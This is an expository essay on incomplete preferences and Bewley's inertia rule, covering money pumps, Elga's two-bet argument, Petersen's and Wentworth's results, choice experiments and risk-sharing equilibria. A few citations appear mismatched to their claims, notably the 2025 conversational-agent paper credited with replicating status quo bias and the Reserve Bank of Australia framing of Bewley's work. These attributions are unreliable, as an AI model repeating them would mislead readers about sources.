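Suppose an agent owns the ticket on H and follows maximality, the permissive rule under which it may choose any undominated option. A trader offers 45 for the ticket. The agent cannot rank the ticket against 45, so it may accept. The trader then offers to sell the ticket back for 46. Buying it would leave the agent with the ticket minus 1, worth between 29 and 59, which it cannot rank against 45 either, so it may accept again. It would then have the ticket and 1 less than it started with, which is worse under every prior, and the trader could repeat the two offers.

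A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) holds that a money pump shows an agent to be irrational only if the agent is otherwise rational and knew in advance which offers were coming. The usual victim has cyclic preferences. Gustafsson describes a new professor who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps that end with the original contract. Looking ahead does not always protect such an agent, because the offers can be arranged so that the agent's own preferences require paying at the first step.

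The owner of the ticket is less exposed, because its preferences allow each swap but do not require it. An agent that satisfies the inertia assumption refuses the first swap, since it does not prefer 45 to the ticket. Such an agent moves only to options it strictly prefers, so if it moves from s₀ through s₁ to sₙ, then sₙ ≻ s₀ by transitivity. As long as its priors and utility function stay the same, no series of trades can leave it with an earlier holding minus a fee. According to *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000), part of the Reserve Bank of Australia's paper on monetary policy, Bewley introduced inertia to prevent inconsistent series of decisions like this.

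The agent's choices can still look irrational. If it owns the ticket, it refuses to swap it for 45. If it owns 45, it refuses to swap that for the ticket plus 1. Yet it always picks the ticket plus 1 over the ticket. An observer who took every choice as evidence of a preference would find a cycle like the professor's. But no trader can get the agent to trade around this cycle, because two of the three choices are refusals to trade.

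In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, Mandler (2005) distinguishes an agent's judgments about what is better for it from the preferences an observer would infer from its choices. The judgments can be transitive but incomplete while the inferred preferences are complete but intransitive, and this need not harm the agent. The threat of exploitation is therefore not enough to show that a rational agent must have a single ranking that is both complete and transitive.

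In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, Mandler (2009) shows that a sequence of trades can lead an agent to an inferior outcome when it cannot rank the options, but never when it is indifferent between them. An agent can therefore trade freely when it is indifferent, but needs inertia or some other safeguard when it cannot rank the options.

### Two bets that the agent refuses

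Bet A pays 14 if H occurs and loses 10 otherwise. Bet B pays 14 if H does not occur and loses 10 if it does. Under a prior that gives H probability p, the expected gain is 24p − 10 from bet A and 14 − 24p from bet B.

| Plan | Expected gain under 0.3 | Expected gain under 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only A | −2.8 | 4.4 |
| Accept only B | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| Accept both | 4 | 4 |

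The agent refuses either bet when it is offered alone, because the bet has an expected loss under at least one prior. If the agent is offered A and then B, and considers each in isolation, it refuses both and gets nothing. Accepting both would have paid 4 whatever happened. An agent with a single prior cannot make this mistake, because A has a positive expected gain if p is above 5/12 and B has one if p is below 7/12, so at least one bet is attractive at every p.

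*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) uses a pair of bets like these to argue that a perfectly rational agent must have a single probability for each event. In Elga's version, each bet wins $15 or loses $10. The agent cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming, and knows that its opinion about H will not change between them. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one bet. It need not accept both, since someone confident of H may want only the bet on H. Maximality and many similar rules allow an agent with a wide range of probabilities to refuse both bets, so Elga rejects these rules.

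Elga offers no further argument for the premise and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who had proposed one of the permissive rules, considered a similar case and accepted the result, denying that an agent has to use the same probability in both decisions. Bewley's agent is in a more awkward position than Levi's, because inertia requires it to refuse both bets if it considers them one at a time.

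Elga rejects the easy solution of evaluating every bet at the midpoint of the probability range, arguing that it defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence does not support an exact probability of 0.45, it is odd for it to support paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the bet wins. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) adds Sarah Moss's result that someone who follows the midpoint rule can bet in a way that no rational agent with a single prior would.

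### What planning can and cannot do

An agent that knows about both offers can compare the four plans in the table. Accepting both is the only plan that beats refusing both under every prior. An inertial agent whose status quo is no bets therefore accepts both.

The agent still has to carry out the plan. Once it has accepted A, adding B changes its expected wealth by 14 − 24p, just as it would if the agent had no other bet, and this is a loss of 0.4 under the prior 0.6. If holding A alone is now the status quo, the agent refuses B. If it foresees this, it refuses A too, because accepting A would leave it with A alone, which it cannot rank against having no bets. As with the coin toss between the two tickets, the plan itself has to become the status quo. The agent then accepts B and gets the sure 4, because stopping with A alone is not better under every prior.

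A maxmin agent does not need to commit itself. If it holds A, its position is worth −2.8, so it accepts B to get a sure 4, although it would refuse B if it held nothing. It foresees this and accepts A. Elga originally counted a rule of this kind among those that allow an agent to refuse both bets, but withdrew the claim in the errata and conceded that the argument does not work against maxmin. Maxmin has a different drawback, since it can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also points out that Elga had not shown that only agents with sharp probabilities satisfy the principle about sequences. Bewley's agent cannot use the maxmin solution, because under independence it judges B the same way whatever else it holds.

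To plan, the agent also needs some idea of what offers will come later. If B arrives as a surprise after the agent has refused A, the sure 4 is no longer available and the agent refuses B as well. An agent with the single prior 0.45 would have accepted both bets, judging each separately. By Gustafsson's standard, refusing both does not make Bewley's agent irrational, since it did not know about the second offer, but it has still missed a certain gain.

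Suppose instead that B will follow A with a known chance q, whether or not H is true. The plan to accept A, and then B if it comes, has an expected gain of

24p − 10 + q(14 − 24p).

This is lowest under the prior 0.3, where it equals 6.8q − 2.8, so it is positive under every prior only if q is greater than 7/17, or about 41%. If q is smaller, no plan beats doing nothing, so the agent refuses A, knowing it will regret the refusal if B comes.

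### Does a plan give the agent a reason?

Elga anticipated the reply that an agent can make plans. In one situation, Sally has refused bet A and must decide whether to accept bet B. In another, she is offered only B. In both, she has the same beliefs about H and cares only about money, and accepting or refusing B has the same consequences. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in one situation and leave her free to refuse it in the other. If Sally dislikes breaking plans, she cares about something besides money, contrary to the example. If she does not, Elga sees no more reason for rationality to forbid breaking plans than to forbid breaking mirrors.

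Elga uses the same case against the idea that refusing each bet is rational but refusing both is not. He also considers whether refusing A could narrow Sally's range of probabilities. In the running example, refusing A would eliminate every prior above 5/12, and B would look good under all the rest. But Sally would have changed her mind about H without any new evidence. Elga compares this to becoming confident that it will rain because you have put on a raincoat.

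The argument about Sally relies on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Bewley's theory conflicts with this principle even when there is no plan, because the host's two guests choose differently although they can reach the same outcomes.

Elga raises a serious problem for anyone who thinks that rationality *requires* people to stick to their plans. A more modest reply is that Sally may accept or refuse B in either situation. If she habitually completes her plans, she never acts against a preference or misses the sure gain, but her preferences and beliefs alone would not guarantee that gain without the habit.

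### Bewley on plans over time

Bewley studied sequences of choices in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*. The agent chooses among programs, each of which specifies what the agent will do in every period and contingency, and looks for an undominated one.

The standard tool for an agent with a single prior is dynamic programming. The agent starts with the last period, works out the best action in each situation it might then face, and uses the value of that action to solve the period before. This works because a program made up of the best continuations is itself the best program. When preferences are incomplete, the parts of an undominated program are still undominated, as long as every prior gives the agent some chance of reaching them, because replacing a dominated part would improve the whole program. But a program made up of undominated parts can be dominated.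 Refusing A is undominated on its own, and so is refusing B, yet accepting both is better than refusing both. Bewley was not the first to look at this problem. *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* cites a 1985 paper by Mordechai Henig on dynamic programming with partially ordered returns.

Bewley developed an analogue of dynamic programming called maxmin programming. A program that maximizes the worst-case gain over the status quo is never dominated, for the same reason as in a single choice. With the two bets, that program is to accept both, which has a worst-case gain of 4, compared with 0 for refusing both, −0.4 for accepting B alone and −2.8 for accepting A alone. The agent must keep measuring gains from its original position. If it accepted A and then measured the gain from B against holding A, the worst case would be −0.4, and it would refuse B and be left with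 A alone.

Limited calculations are sometimes enough to achieve an undominated program, so the agent may not need a detailed plan for every contingency. The calculations could ignore unlikely contingencies as well as distant states. Such an agent behaves much like what Herbert Simon called a satisficer, someone who looks for an option that is good enough and not necessarily the best.

A program is undominated if it is the best one under at least one prior in the set, so an agent that takes shortcuts in its calculations can still choose an undominated program. Suppose that its priors for H range from 0.3 to 0.6, and that a shortcut leads it to act as if the probability were 0.45, when a full calculation would have led it to act on 0.47. Its program is still undominated, because it is optimal under the prior of 0.45. The same choice might have been a mistake if 0.47 were the agent's only prior.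 But some shortcuts are too crude. If the agent leaves bet B out of its calculations, it refuses A, then refuses B, and ends up with a dominated program.

### Petersen's result

An agent can also avoid both the money pump and the missed gain without favoring the status quo. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proves this for agents that follow a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it is both *unexploitable* and *opportunistic*. An unexploitable agent's preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. The paper is motivated by Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that are willing to shut down, which would be of little use if such systems predictably harmed their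 own interests.

Petersen assumes only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, a condition known as Suzumura consistency. Preferences need not be complete or even transitive. When there is no uncertainty, Suzumura consistency is enough to make an agent unexploitable, even one that never looks ahead.

Opportunism needs a rule for choosing between incomparable options. Petersen starts from strong maximality, a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). It eliminates dominated options and then any option that the agent considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen adds a memory of earlier options, so that among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent also drops any that was less choiceworthy than another of them at an earlier point.

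In the money pump, the agent may swap the ticket for 45. Both 45 and the ticket minus 1 are then acceptable, but the ticket minus 1 was unacceptable at the start, when the agent could have kept the ticket, so the agent keeps the 45. In the two-bet problem, the agent must accept B if it has refused A, because refusing both was dominated from the start. If it has accepted A, it may accept or refuse B. The rule satisfies Elga's premise, but only by placing different requirements on Sally in the two situations, and Elga thinks rational requirements cannot differ in this way. Petersen can reply that the rule never requires Sally to choose against a preference.

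Petersen proves that, when there is no uncertainty, an agent following the rule never reaches an outcome dominated by another it could have reached from the start. With chance events, the proofs assume that the agent's ranking of the remaining plans stays stable over time and that it evaluates a plan by averaging over what would follow each event. If the agent picks any acceptable plan at each point, they also assume that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backward from its own future choices can do without this last assumption, but it still needs the memory, because Petersen shows that working backward with ordinary strong maximality can lead to a dominated outcome.

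Petersen's theorems assume precise beliefs, so the agent's indecision is about tastes. The theorem for choices without uncertainty still covers the two bets, because the agent knows which offers are coming and each combination of bets can be treated as an outcome. It is less clear what happens when a Bewley agent learns something about H between choices, since its ranking of the remaining plans may change.

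### A committee whose members hold vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes an agent that keeps pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom, and mushroom when offered pepperoni. It behaves like a committee of two in which one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and either can veto a change. The members play the same role as the criteria in Masatlioglu and Ok's first model. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind, with enough members, can represent any preferences without cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. Wentworth's examples include a financial market, whose traders will not spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves.

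Wentworth left out uncertainty and conjectured that a similar result would hold for committees whose members assign probabilities. Bewley's theorem already provides such a committee for agents that satisfy its axioms. The committee has one member for each prior, and all members share the same utility function. In the running example, two members are enough, one with a prior of 0.3 and the other with a prior of 0.6.

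Wentworth originally thought that such a committee need not follow a dominated strategy, but he changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that its members would do better to trade their vetoes. With the two bets, for example, the member with the prior 0.3 vetoes A and wants B, while the member with the prior 0.6 vetoes B and wants A. If each gives up their veto, both get 4 instead of nothing.

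Wentworth and Lorell extend this idea to trades that arrive at random. Suppose an agent can sometimes swap the ticket for 45, and sometimes swap 45 for the ticket plus 1, but vetoes both trades. It could instead commit in advance to accept each kind of trade with some probability, chosen so that it ends up with 45 just as often as before. It would then have the ticket plus 1 more often and the plain ticket less often, which every member prefers. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, at least wherever an option is incomparable with two others that the agent can rank.

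They present this as a sketch and acknowledge several gaps. The members have to agree on how often each trade will come up. The members also ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which is strange unless someone else designed the agent.

Petersen disputes the conclusion. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent that knows it can swap the ticket for 45, and then 45 for the ticket plus 1, must accept the first swap, because keeping the plain ticket is dominated by the ticket plus 1. But it may then either stop at 45 or go on to the ticket plus 1, so it avoids the loss without ranking those two. Petersen also finds that if options the agent had not thought of keep appearing, the rule can force some choices between incomparable options, but never all of them. This result assumes that comparability is transitive, which fails for Bewley's agent because it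 can rank 20 against both the ticket and 45 but cannot rank the ticket against 45.

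## Laboratory tests of incomplete preferences and inertia

Incomplete preferences are hard to detect in an experiment because experimenters can observe only choices, and someone who cannot rank two options still ends up with one of them. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, describe an early attempt to get around this problem. In 2006 Danan and Ziegelmeyer let subjects postpone a choice between a gamble and a sure amount to a later session, and subjects did so even when postponing cost them a little. But people may postpone a choice just to keep their options open, so later experimenters looked for behavior that complete preferences could not produce.

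### Handing the choice to chance

At Maastricht University, Cettolin and Riedl asked subjects to make 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Subjects won €15 if the ball drawn was the color they had picked. Over the 21 choices, Urn A went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Urn B held a mixture known only to the colleague who had filled it. Subjects could choose either urn or tick a middle box marked "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

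Someone with a single probability for Urn B should tick the middle box at most once, when the known chance equals that probability. A maxmin agent should also tick it at most once, because it values Urn B at the lowest probability in its range. An agent with incomplete preferences and probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6 cannot rank the urns when the known chance is 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 or 0.55, so it might tick the box five times.

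Cettolin and Riedl recruited 55 people and excluded 20 who had made an obviously inferior choice at one end of the scale. Of the remaining 35, 23% never ticked the box, 29% ticked it once and 48% ticked it more than once, mostly in consecutive rows. The last group was only 17 people, but the full sample gave similar results.

A second group faced the same choices with a prize of €20 for Urn B, and about 60% of the 38 people analyzed ticked the box more than once. If subjects have a range of priors, the higher prize should make them hesitate at higher known chances, and over a wider range of them. With linear utility, for example, a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 of winning €20 is worth as much as a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 of winning €15. The second group ticked the box significantly more often than the first at 0.55 and 0.60. The average number of ticks was also higher, at 2.6 compared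 with 2.1, but this difference was not statistically significant.

To check whether subjects ticked the box whenever the difference seemed too small to matter, Cettolin and Riedl gave 50 other people the same choices with a sure €7.50 in place of Urn B. Of those analyzed, 90% ticked the box at most once. This result also counts against indecision about tastes, because someone unsure how much risk to take should have trouble choosing between a gamble and €7.50 at several different chances of winning. A separate task with 33 lotteries suggested that treating neighboring probabilities as practically the same could explain the choices of only three of the 17.

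### A preference for randomizing

A person could also tick the middle box because they like the coin toss between the urns that it gives them. People who dislike ambiguity may value mixtures as a hedge. The maxmin agent gains nothing from this mixture, since Urn A offers the same chance whatever is in Urn B. But some more general models of complete preferences drop the axiom that implies this, and an agent that fits one of them could strictly prefer the coin toss in several rows.

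In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added an experiment to separate incomplete preferences from a preference for randomizing by measuring how much subjects would pay for the coin toss. Someone who keeps choosing the toss because they prefer it to either urn should be willing to pay something for it, while someone who cannot rank the urns has no such reason to pay. Among subjects who repeatedly chose the toss, about half behaved consistently with incomplete preferences, about a third showed a preference for randomizing, and the rest fitted both explanations. Incomplete preferences would then account for roughly a quarter of all participants. The true share could be higher, because someone who cannot rank the urns also cannot rank either urn against the toss minus a small fee, and so might pay the fee anyway.

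Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, devised a test that does not rely on a fee. They showed 218 University of Toronto undergraduates pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger. Every bet had the same prize, 30 Canadian dollars, so only beliefs could make the choice difficult. For each shape, subjects stated which known chance of the prize was as good as a bet on that shape, and they could give a range. The computer then drew a known chance. Subjects got that chance if it was above their range and the bet if it was below, and a coin toss decided if it was inside. A third question let them choose between the two bets or mix them in any proportion.

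Let H be the event that the left shape is larger. The agent in the running example would report a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for the left shape and 0.4 to 0.7 for the right. The following argument shows that these answers do not fit complete preferences that favor hedging:

1. The agent accepts a coin toss between the left bet and a known chance of 0.6. If its preferences are complete, it must consider this toss at least as good as the 0.6 chance alone.
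2. In the same way, it must consider a toss between the right bet and a known chance of 0.7 at least as good as the 0.7 chance, and therefore better than 0.6.
3. If it likes hedging, it must also consider an equal mixture of the two tosses at least as good as 0.6.
4. The mixture gives the agent each bet with a chance of one quarter. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the total chance of the prize is ¼ + ¼(0.6 + 0.7) = 0.575, whichever shape is larger.

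The agent would then judge a 0.575 chance of the prize at least as good as a 0.6 chance, which is absurd. An agent with incomplete preferences avoids this conclusion at the first step, because it can accept a coin toss without judging it at least as good as the alternative.

Subjects gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 90% of those rounds, their answers were inconsistent with a class of complete preferences that includes maxmin. In 43% of them, or about a sixth of all rounds, the answers were inconsistent with any complete preference that favors hedging and satisfies a weak form of transitivity. The answers in 53% of all rounds were consistent with a single probability, and 12% of subjects gave such answers in every round. Most people therefore seem to have incomplete preferences about some comparisons but not others.

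One pair of images illustrates the difference between indifference and incomparability. Subjects compared two squares in one round and two rectangles of almost the same areas in another. They correctly identified the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. With the squares, half the subjects valued both bets at exactly 0.5, and 32% gave a range. With the rectangles, which require weighing length against width, only 18% valued both bets at 0.5, and 54% gave a range.

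Halevy and colleagues also checked their data against Bewley's model, assuming that subjects randomize when they cannot rank two bets. If the range for one shape runs from a to b, the range for the other should run from 1−b to 1−a, so the four endpoints should average 0.5. In 51% of the rounds with a range, the average was between 0.49 and 0.51. This is encouraging, but a subject who gives the same range centered on 0.5 for both shapes also passes, whatever the reason.

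### Indecision about beliefs or about tastes

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, took a more direct approach by letting people say that they did not know. They recruited 639 Americans online. The gambles' payoffs depended on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Subjects compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. In each comparison, they could rank one gamble above the other, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know".

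To encourage careful answers, Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each subject's preferences from their answers, ignoring every "I don't know", and paid them according to what the estimate implied about gambles they had not been asked to compare. Halevy and colleagues object that this procedure does not guarantee that honest answers are best for the subject, and that subjects could not get the algorithm to account for a preference for randomizing.

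In this experiment, 39% of subjects answered "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. Subjects seemed to distinguish this answer from indifference. When a gamble was compared with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. In a separate treatment with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs and made others needlessly complicated to work out. The share who answered "I don't know" at least once rose to 76%.

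Beliefs mattered less than Bewley's theory would suggest. Among the 47% of subjects who were unsure of the probability of a verb, 43% had answered "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure of it. Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with about 300 new subjects and told them the probability, and 37% still answered "I don't know" at least once. They conclude that most of the indecision concerned tastes, in this case how much risk to take.

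This result is compatible with Cettolin and Riedl's, even though their subjects had little trouble ranking gambles against €7.50. A person who answers "I don't know" in 3% of comparisons would do so less than once in 21 choices on average, which is about what Cettolin and Riedl saw when there was no ambiguity. Their urns also offered identical prizes, so subjects who hesitated between them must have been unsure about the chances. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles differed in what they paid in each state, so attitudes to risk mattered as well. Bewley's model therefore fits the urns and the shapes better than it fits choices between gambles with different prizes.

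### Keeping an ambiguous bet

Subjects in these experiments had no status quo to keep, and many randomized when they could not rank the options. Their choices are evidence for incomplete preferences but not for the inertia assumption. Testing that assumption requires experiments in which people already own something.

The best-known test is by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who gave 486 students hypothetical decisions in 1988 and found a pronounced status quo bias. According to *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), Qinyu Xiao and colleagues have since repeated four of the scenarios and found strong support for the bias in three, which concerned budgets, investments and jobs. Decisions like these involve ambiguity, but also habit, effort and doubts about what one wants.

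Roca, Hogarth and Maule (*Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias*, 2006) isolated ambiguity by using Ellsberg's two urns. They asked 180 students at Leeds to imagine winning £10 for guessing the color of a ball. In a control group of 72 who owned nothing, most chose the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over the urn whose mix was unknown. Another 41 students first received a ticket for the unknown urn and could exchange it for one for the known urn. They kept the unknown urn significantly more often than the control group chose it. A third group of 67, who had picked their color before hearing about the exchange, kept the unknown urn even more often. Roca and colleagues found the same reluctance to exchange in two further experiments, one with 78 students and some real payments, and one about stocks.

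These students tended to keep the ambiguous bet, which Bewley's rule predicts but maxmin does not. Roca and colleagues suggest that those who had picked a color kept the ticket more often because they would regret giving up a bet that then won. Another possible explanation, based on Bewley's theory, is that an owner who hasn't picked a color can toss a coin for it, which makes the two tickets equally good. After picking, the owner can no longer hedge this way, and the tickets are incomparable.

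### When both options are equally uncertain

Roca and colleagues' first experiment left open whether people would have been just as attached to a bet with known odds. In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?* (2017), Sautua gave participants one of two real gambles at random and let them switch to the other for a small bonus. In some conditions both gambles had the same known chance of winning, and in others both were equally ambiguous. Sautua concluded that regret aversion was as important a source of inertia as indecision caused by ambiguity.

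*Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification* (Sautua, 2016) reports a related experiment that compares choices under known and unknown odds. At the University of California, Los Angeles, 51 participants chose five lucky numbers and one of two ten-sided dice, and would win $10 if the die showed one of their numbers. Another 49 chose a color and one of two bags of red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Everyone was then offered an extra 10 cents to switch to the other die or bag.

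Someone with a die should switch, because the other die offers the same chance of winning and switching earns a bonus. Many did not, and indecision about probabilities cannot explain why. Suppose that the chance of drawing the winning color from each bag could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Switching bags then has an expected gain between −$2.90 and $3.10, so a 10-cent bonus is far too small to make Bewley's agent switch. Participants with bags showed more inertia than those with dice, as the theory predicts.

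The bags were only mildly ambiguous, however. Sautua's assistant drew the number of red balls in each bag from a cup containing the numbers 0 to 10. Someone who averaged over these eleven equally likely possibilities would have calculated a chance of exactly one half for each bag, and should have taken the bonus.

The results of the next stage fit Bewley's theory less well. Participants could now split their bet between both bags, winning $5 for each success. Splitting was more common with bags than with dice, and the people who had refused to switch bags accounted for the difference. If these people could not rank the two bags, they should generally have been unable to rank their own bag against an even split, and under the inertia assumption they would then have kept their own bag.

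Maltz and Romagnoli instead measured the bias by asking 143 students at New York University the same questions twice. The students first chose between each of 15 alternatives and a gamble that paid $10 for a white chip drawn from a bag and $4 for a black one. Later the researchers gave them that gamble and offered to exchange it for each alternative. Some bags held 50 chips of each color. For the others, the last two digits of a stock index at the end of the session would set the number of white chips, so nobody could know or control it in advance.

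When only the alternative was ambiguous, owning the first gamble made students 12 percentage points more likely to choose it. When only the gamble they owned was ambiguous, the effect was 10 points. It was 4 points when neither gamble was ambiguous and 1 point when both were, and neither effect was statistically significant. Bewley's theory correctly predicts the first three results, but it also predicts a bias when both gambles are ambiguous, where the experiment found no significant effect.

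Status quo bias can also appear without ambiguity. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou, 2021), students at St Andrews made a single choice among real lotteries with known odds. Two of the lotteries had the same expected value, but one was riskier. With neither as the default, 34% of 74 students chose the riskier one, and 45% of another 78 did when the menu also included an inferior third lottery. When the riskier lottery was the default on this longer menu, 61% of 59 students kept it. Many students had worked out that the expected values were equal. Bewley's theory also allows anyone who was indifferent for that reason to keep the default, but Sautua's bonus rules out indifference as an explanation for the dice results.

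| Experiment | Status quo | Alternative | Bias found? | Does Bewley predict a bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | ambiguous | known odds | yes | yes |
| Maltz and Romagnoli | known odds | ambiguous | yes | yes |
| Maltz and Romagnoli | ambiguous | known odds | yes | yes |
| Maltz and Romagnoli | ambiguous | ambiguous | no | yes |
| Maltz and Romagnoli | known odds | known odds | no | no |
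| Sautua (2016) | ambiguous | ambiguous | yes | yes |
| Sautua (2016) | known odds | known odds | yes, but weaker | no |
| Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou | known odds | known odds | yes | only if indifferent |

### Why the results differ

The experimental results agree when exactly one option is ambiguous. When both options are equally uncertain, Sautua found inertia, but Maltz and Romagnoli did not.

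Part of the difference may come from the designs. Maltz and Romagnoli's students answered the same questions twice, and Roca and colleagues warn that people who try to be consistent will show less bias. Sautua's participants in 2016 had picked their own numbers or color and their own die or bag. They may have feared regretting a switch away from their own pick, which would explain why they showed inertia even with dice, while students who were given a gamble did not.

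Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that inertia depends on how dissimilar the options are. People may find it easy to compare two gambles on known bags, or two on unknown bags, but hard to compare one of each. This fits Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that people tended to answer "I don't know" about gambles whose payoffs were far apart, and to report indifference about gambles whose payoffs were closer together. But Sautua's two bags were as similar as they could be, and participants whose gambles used bags still showed more inertia than those whose gambles used dice.

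Bewley's theory might also predict little bias between two ambiguous gambles if people believe that their chances are linked. Suppose a student owns a gamble paying $10 on white and $4 on black, and can exchange it for one paying $13 on white and $2 on black. Suppose also that the chance of white in an unknown bag ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. If only the alternative is ambiguous, the expected gain from exchanging ranges from −$1.70 to $1.60. If both gambles are ambiguous and their chances can differ, it ranges from −$2.30 to $2.80, so the student should be even more reluctant to exchange. But if every prior gives both bags the same chance of white, the gain ranges only from −$0.50 to $1.00, and the student will be able to rank more of the alternatives against the gamble they own.

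Maltz and Romagnoli filled both unknown bags by the same procedure, using two different stock indices, so students may well have thought of the two as linked. If Sautua's participants had thought the same about their bags, the bags would have been equally good, and the 10 cents should then have persuaded everyone to switch. Bewley's theory can therefore explain both results only if Maltz and Romagnoli's students linked their two bags and Sautua's participants did not. To test this, an experimenter would have to ask people how they think the two bags compare, as well as what they believe about each.

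## Why traders may refuse every price

In the experiments, the experimenter stood ready to trade, so only one person's reluctance mattered. In a market, a buyer and a seller must agree on a price. If both favor what they already have, there may be no price that both will accept.

### Two traders and one ticket

Ann owns the ticket on H and Ben has cash. Both have utility linear in money. If each has a single prior, any difference between their priors is enough for a trade. Suppose Ann gives H a probability of 0.45 and Ben gives it 0.65. The ticket is worth 45 to her and 65 to him, so both expect to gain at any price in between. If Ben were the more pessimistic one, Ann would buy a second ticket from him, in the form of a promise to pay her 100 if H occurs.

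Now suppose that Ann's priors run from 0.3 to 0.6 and Ben's from 0.5 to 0.8. The midpoints are still 0.45 and 0.65, but Ann sells only above 60 and Ben buys only below 50, so no price suits both. The gap is even wider in the other direction, because Ann buys only below 30 and Ben sells only above 80. They do trade if Ann's priors run from 0.3 to 0.4 and Ben's from 0.6 to 0.7. Ann then sells above 40 and Ben buys below 60, and at a price of 50 each expects to gain between 10 and 20.

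The difference is that only the first two ranges overlap. If Ann and Ben share a prior, her expected gain from any trade under that prior is his expected loss, so no trade can be better for both under every prior they hold. If they share no prior, a separating hyperplane gives a trade that both prefer. Carlier and Dana (2011), in *Pareto optima and equilibria when preferences are incompletely known*, prove this for any number of traders and states.

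With more than two traders, a group can agree on a bet even when no two of its members would bet with each other. Suppose three people bet on a race among three horses. The first is sure that horse 1 has a 25% chance of winning, but knows only that each of the others has at least 25%. The second thinks the same about horse 2, and the third about horse 3. Any two of them share a prior, so no pair will bet. But no prior gives all three horses 25%, so the three have no prior in common, and all three like this bet: each person pays 20 if their own horse wins and receives 10 if another horse does. Under every prior they hold, each expects to gain 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5.

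### Sharing risk in a whole economy

Most people trade to insure themselves, not because they disagree. Suppose one farmer earns 200 in a wet summer and 100 in a dry one, while another earns 100 in a wet summer and 200 in a dry one, so together they always earn 300. Both are risk averse, with logarithmic utility. If both give a wet summer a probability of 0.5, the first farmer will agree to pay the second 50 in a wet summer and receive 50 in a dry one, and each will have 150 either way.

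Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, worked out what happens in a general equilibrium model when traders have Bewley's preferences. The main tool is the risk-adjusted prior. For an agent with prior p who will consume x(s) in state s, it is

q(s) = p(s)u′(x(s)) / Σ_t p(t)u′(x(t)),

where u′ is the extra utility from a little more money. The adjustment gives more weight to states in which the agent is poor. With a prior of 0.5, the first farmer's risk-adjusted probability of a wet summer is only one third, because she has twice as much money in that state. She would therefore sell a small claim on a wet summer at any price above a third of what it pays.

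An agent with a set of priors has a set of risk-adjusted priors. An allocation is efficient if no other division of the same resources is better for everyone. When everyone consumes something in every state, an allocation is efficient exactly when all the agents share at least one risk-adjusted prior. This is Ann and Ben's condition applied to small trades.

If both farmers' priors for a wet summer run from 0.3 to 0.7, the first farmer's risk-adjusted range is 0.18 to 0.54 and the second's is 0.46 to 0.82. These ranges overlap, so the farmers do not trade, although each would welcome insurance under many of their priors. With priors from 0.4 to 0.6, the ranges are 0.25 to 0.43 and 0.57 to 0.75, and some trade benefits both. As they swap, their incomes become more even and the ranges move toward each other. The ranges meet when the farmers have swapped 20, after which no further trade benefits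 both.

The table gives the equilibria in which the farmers exchange wet-summer money for dry-summer money one for one and each prefers the result to no trade under every prior. There can be other equilibria at different rates of exchange.

| Priors for a wet summer | Amount swapped in equilibrium | Is full insurance (a swap of 50) possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 50 | yes |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | anything from 35 to 65 | yes |
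| 0.4 to 0.6 | anything from 20 to about 40 | no |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | none | no |

The second and third rows illustrate indeterminacy, meaning that a continuous range of outcomes satisfies the conditions for equilibrium. Rigotti and Shannon found that it arises whatever the traders' initial endowments are. They also gave conditions under which uncertainty leaves some assets untraded, as in the last row.

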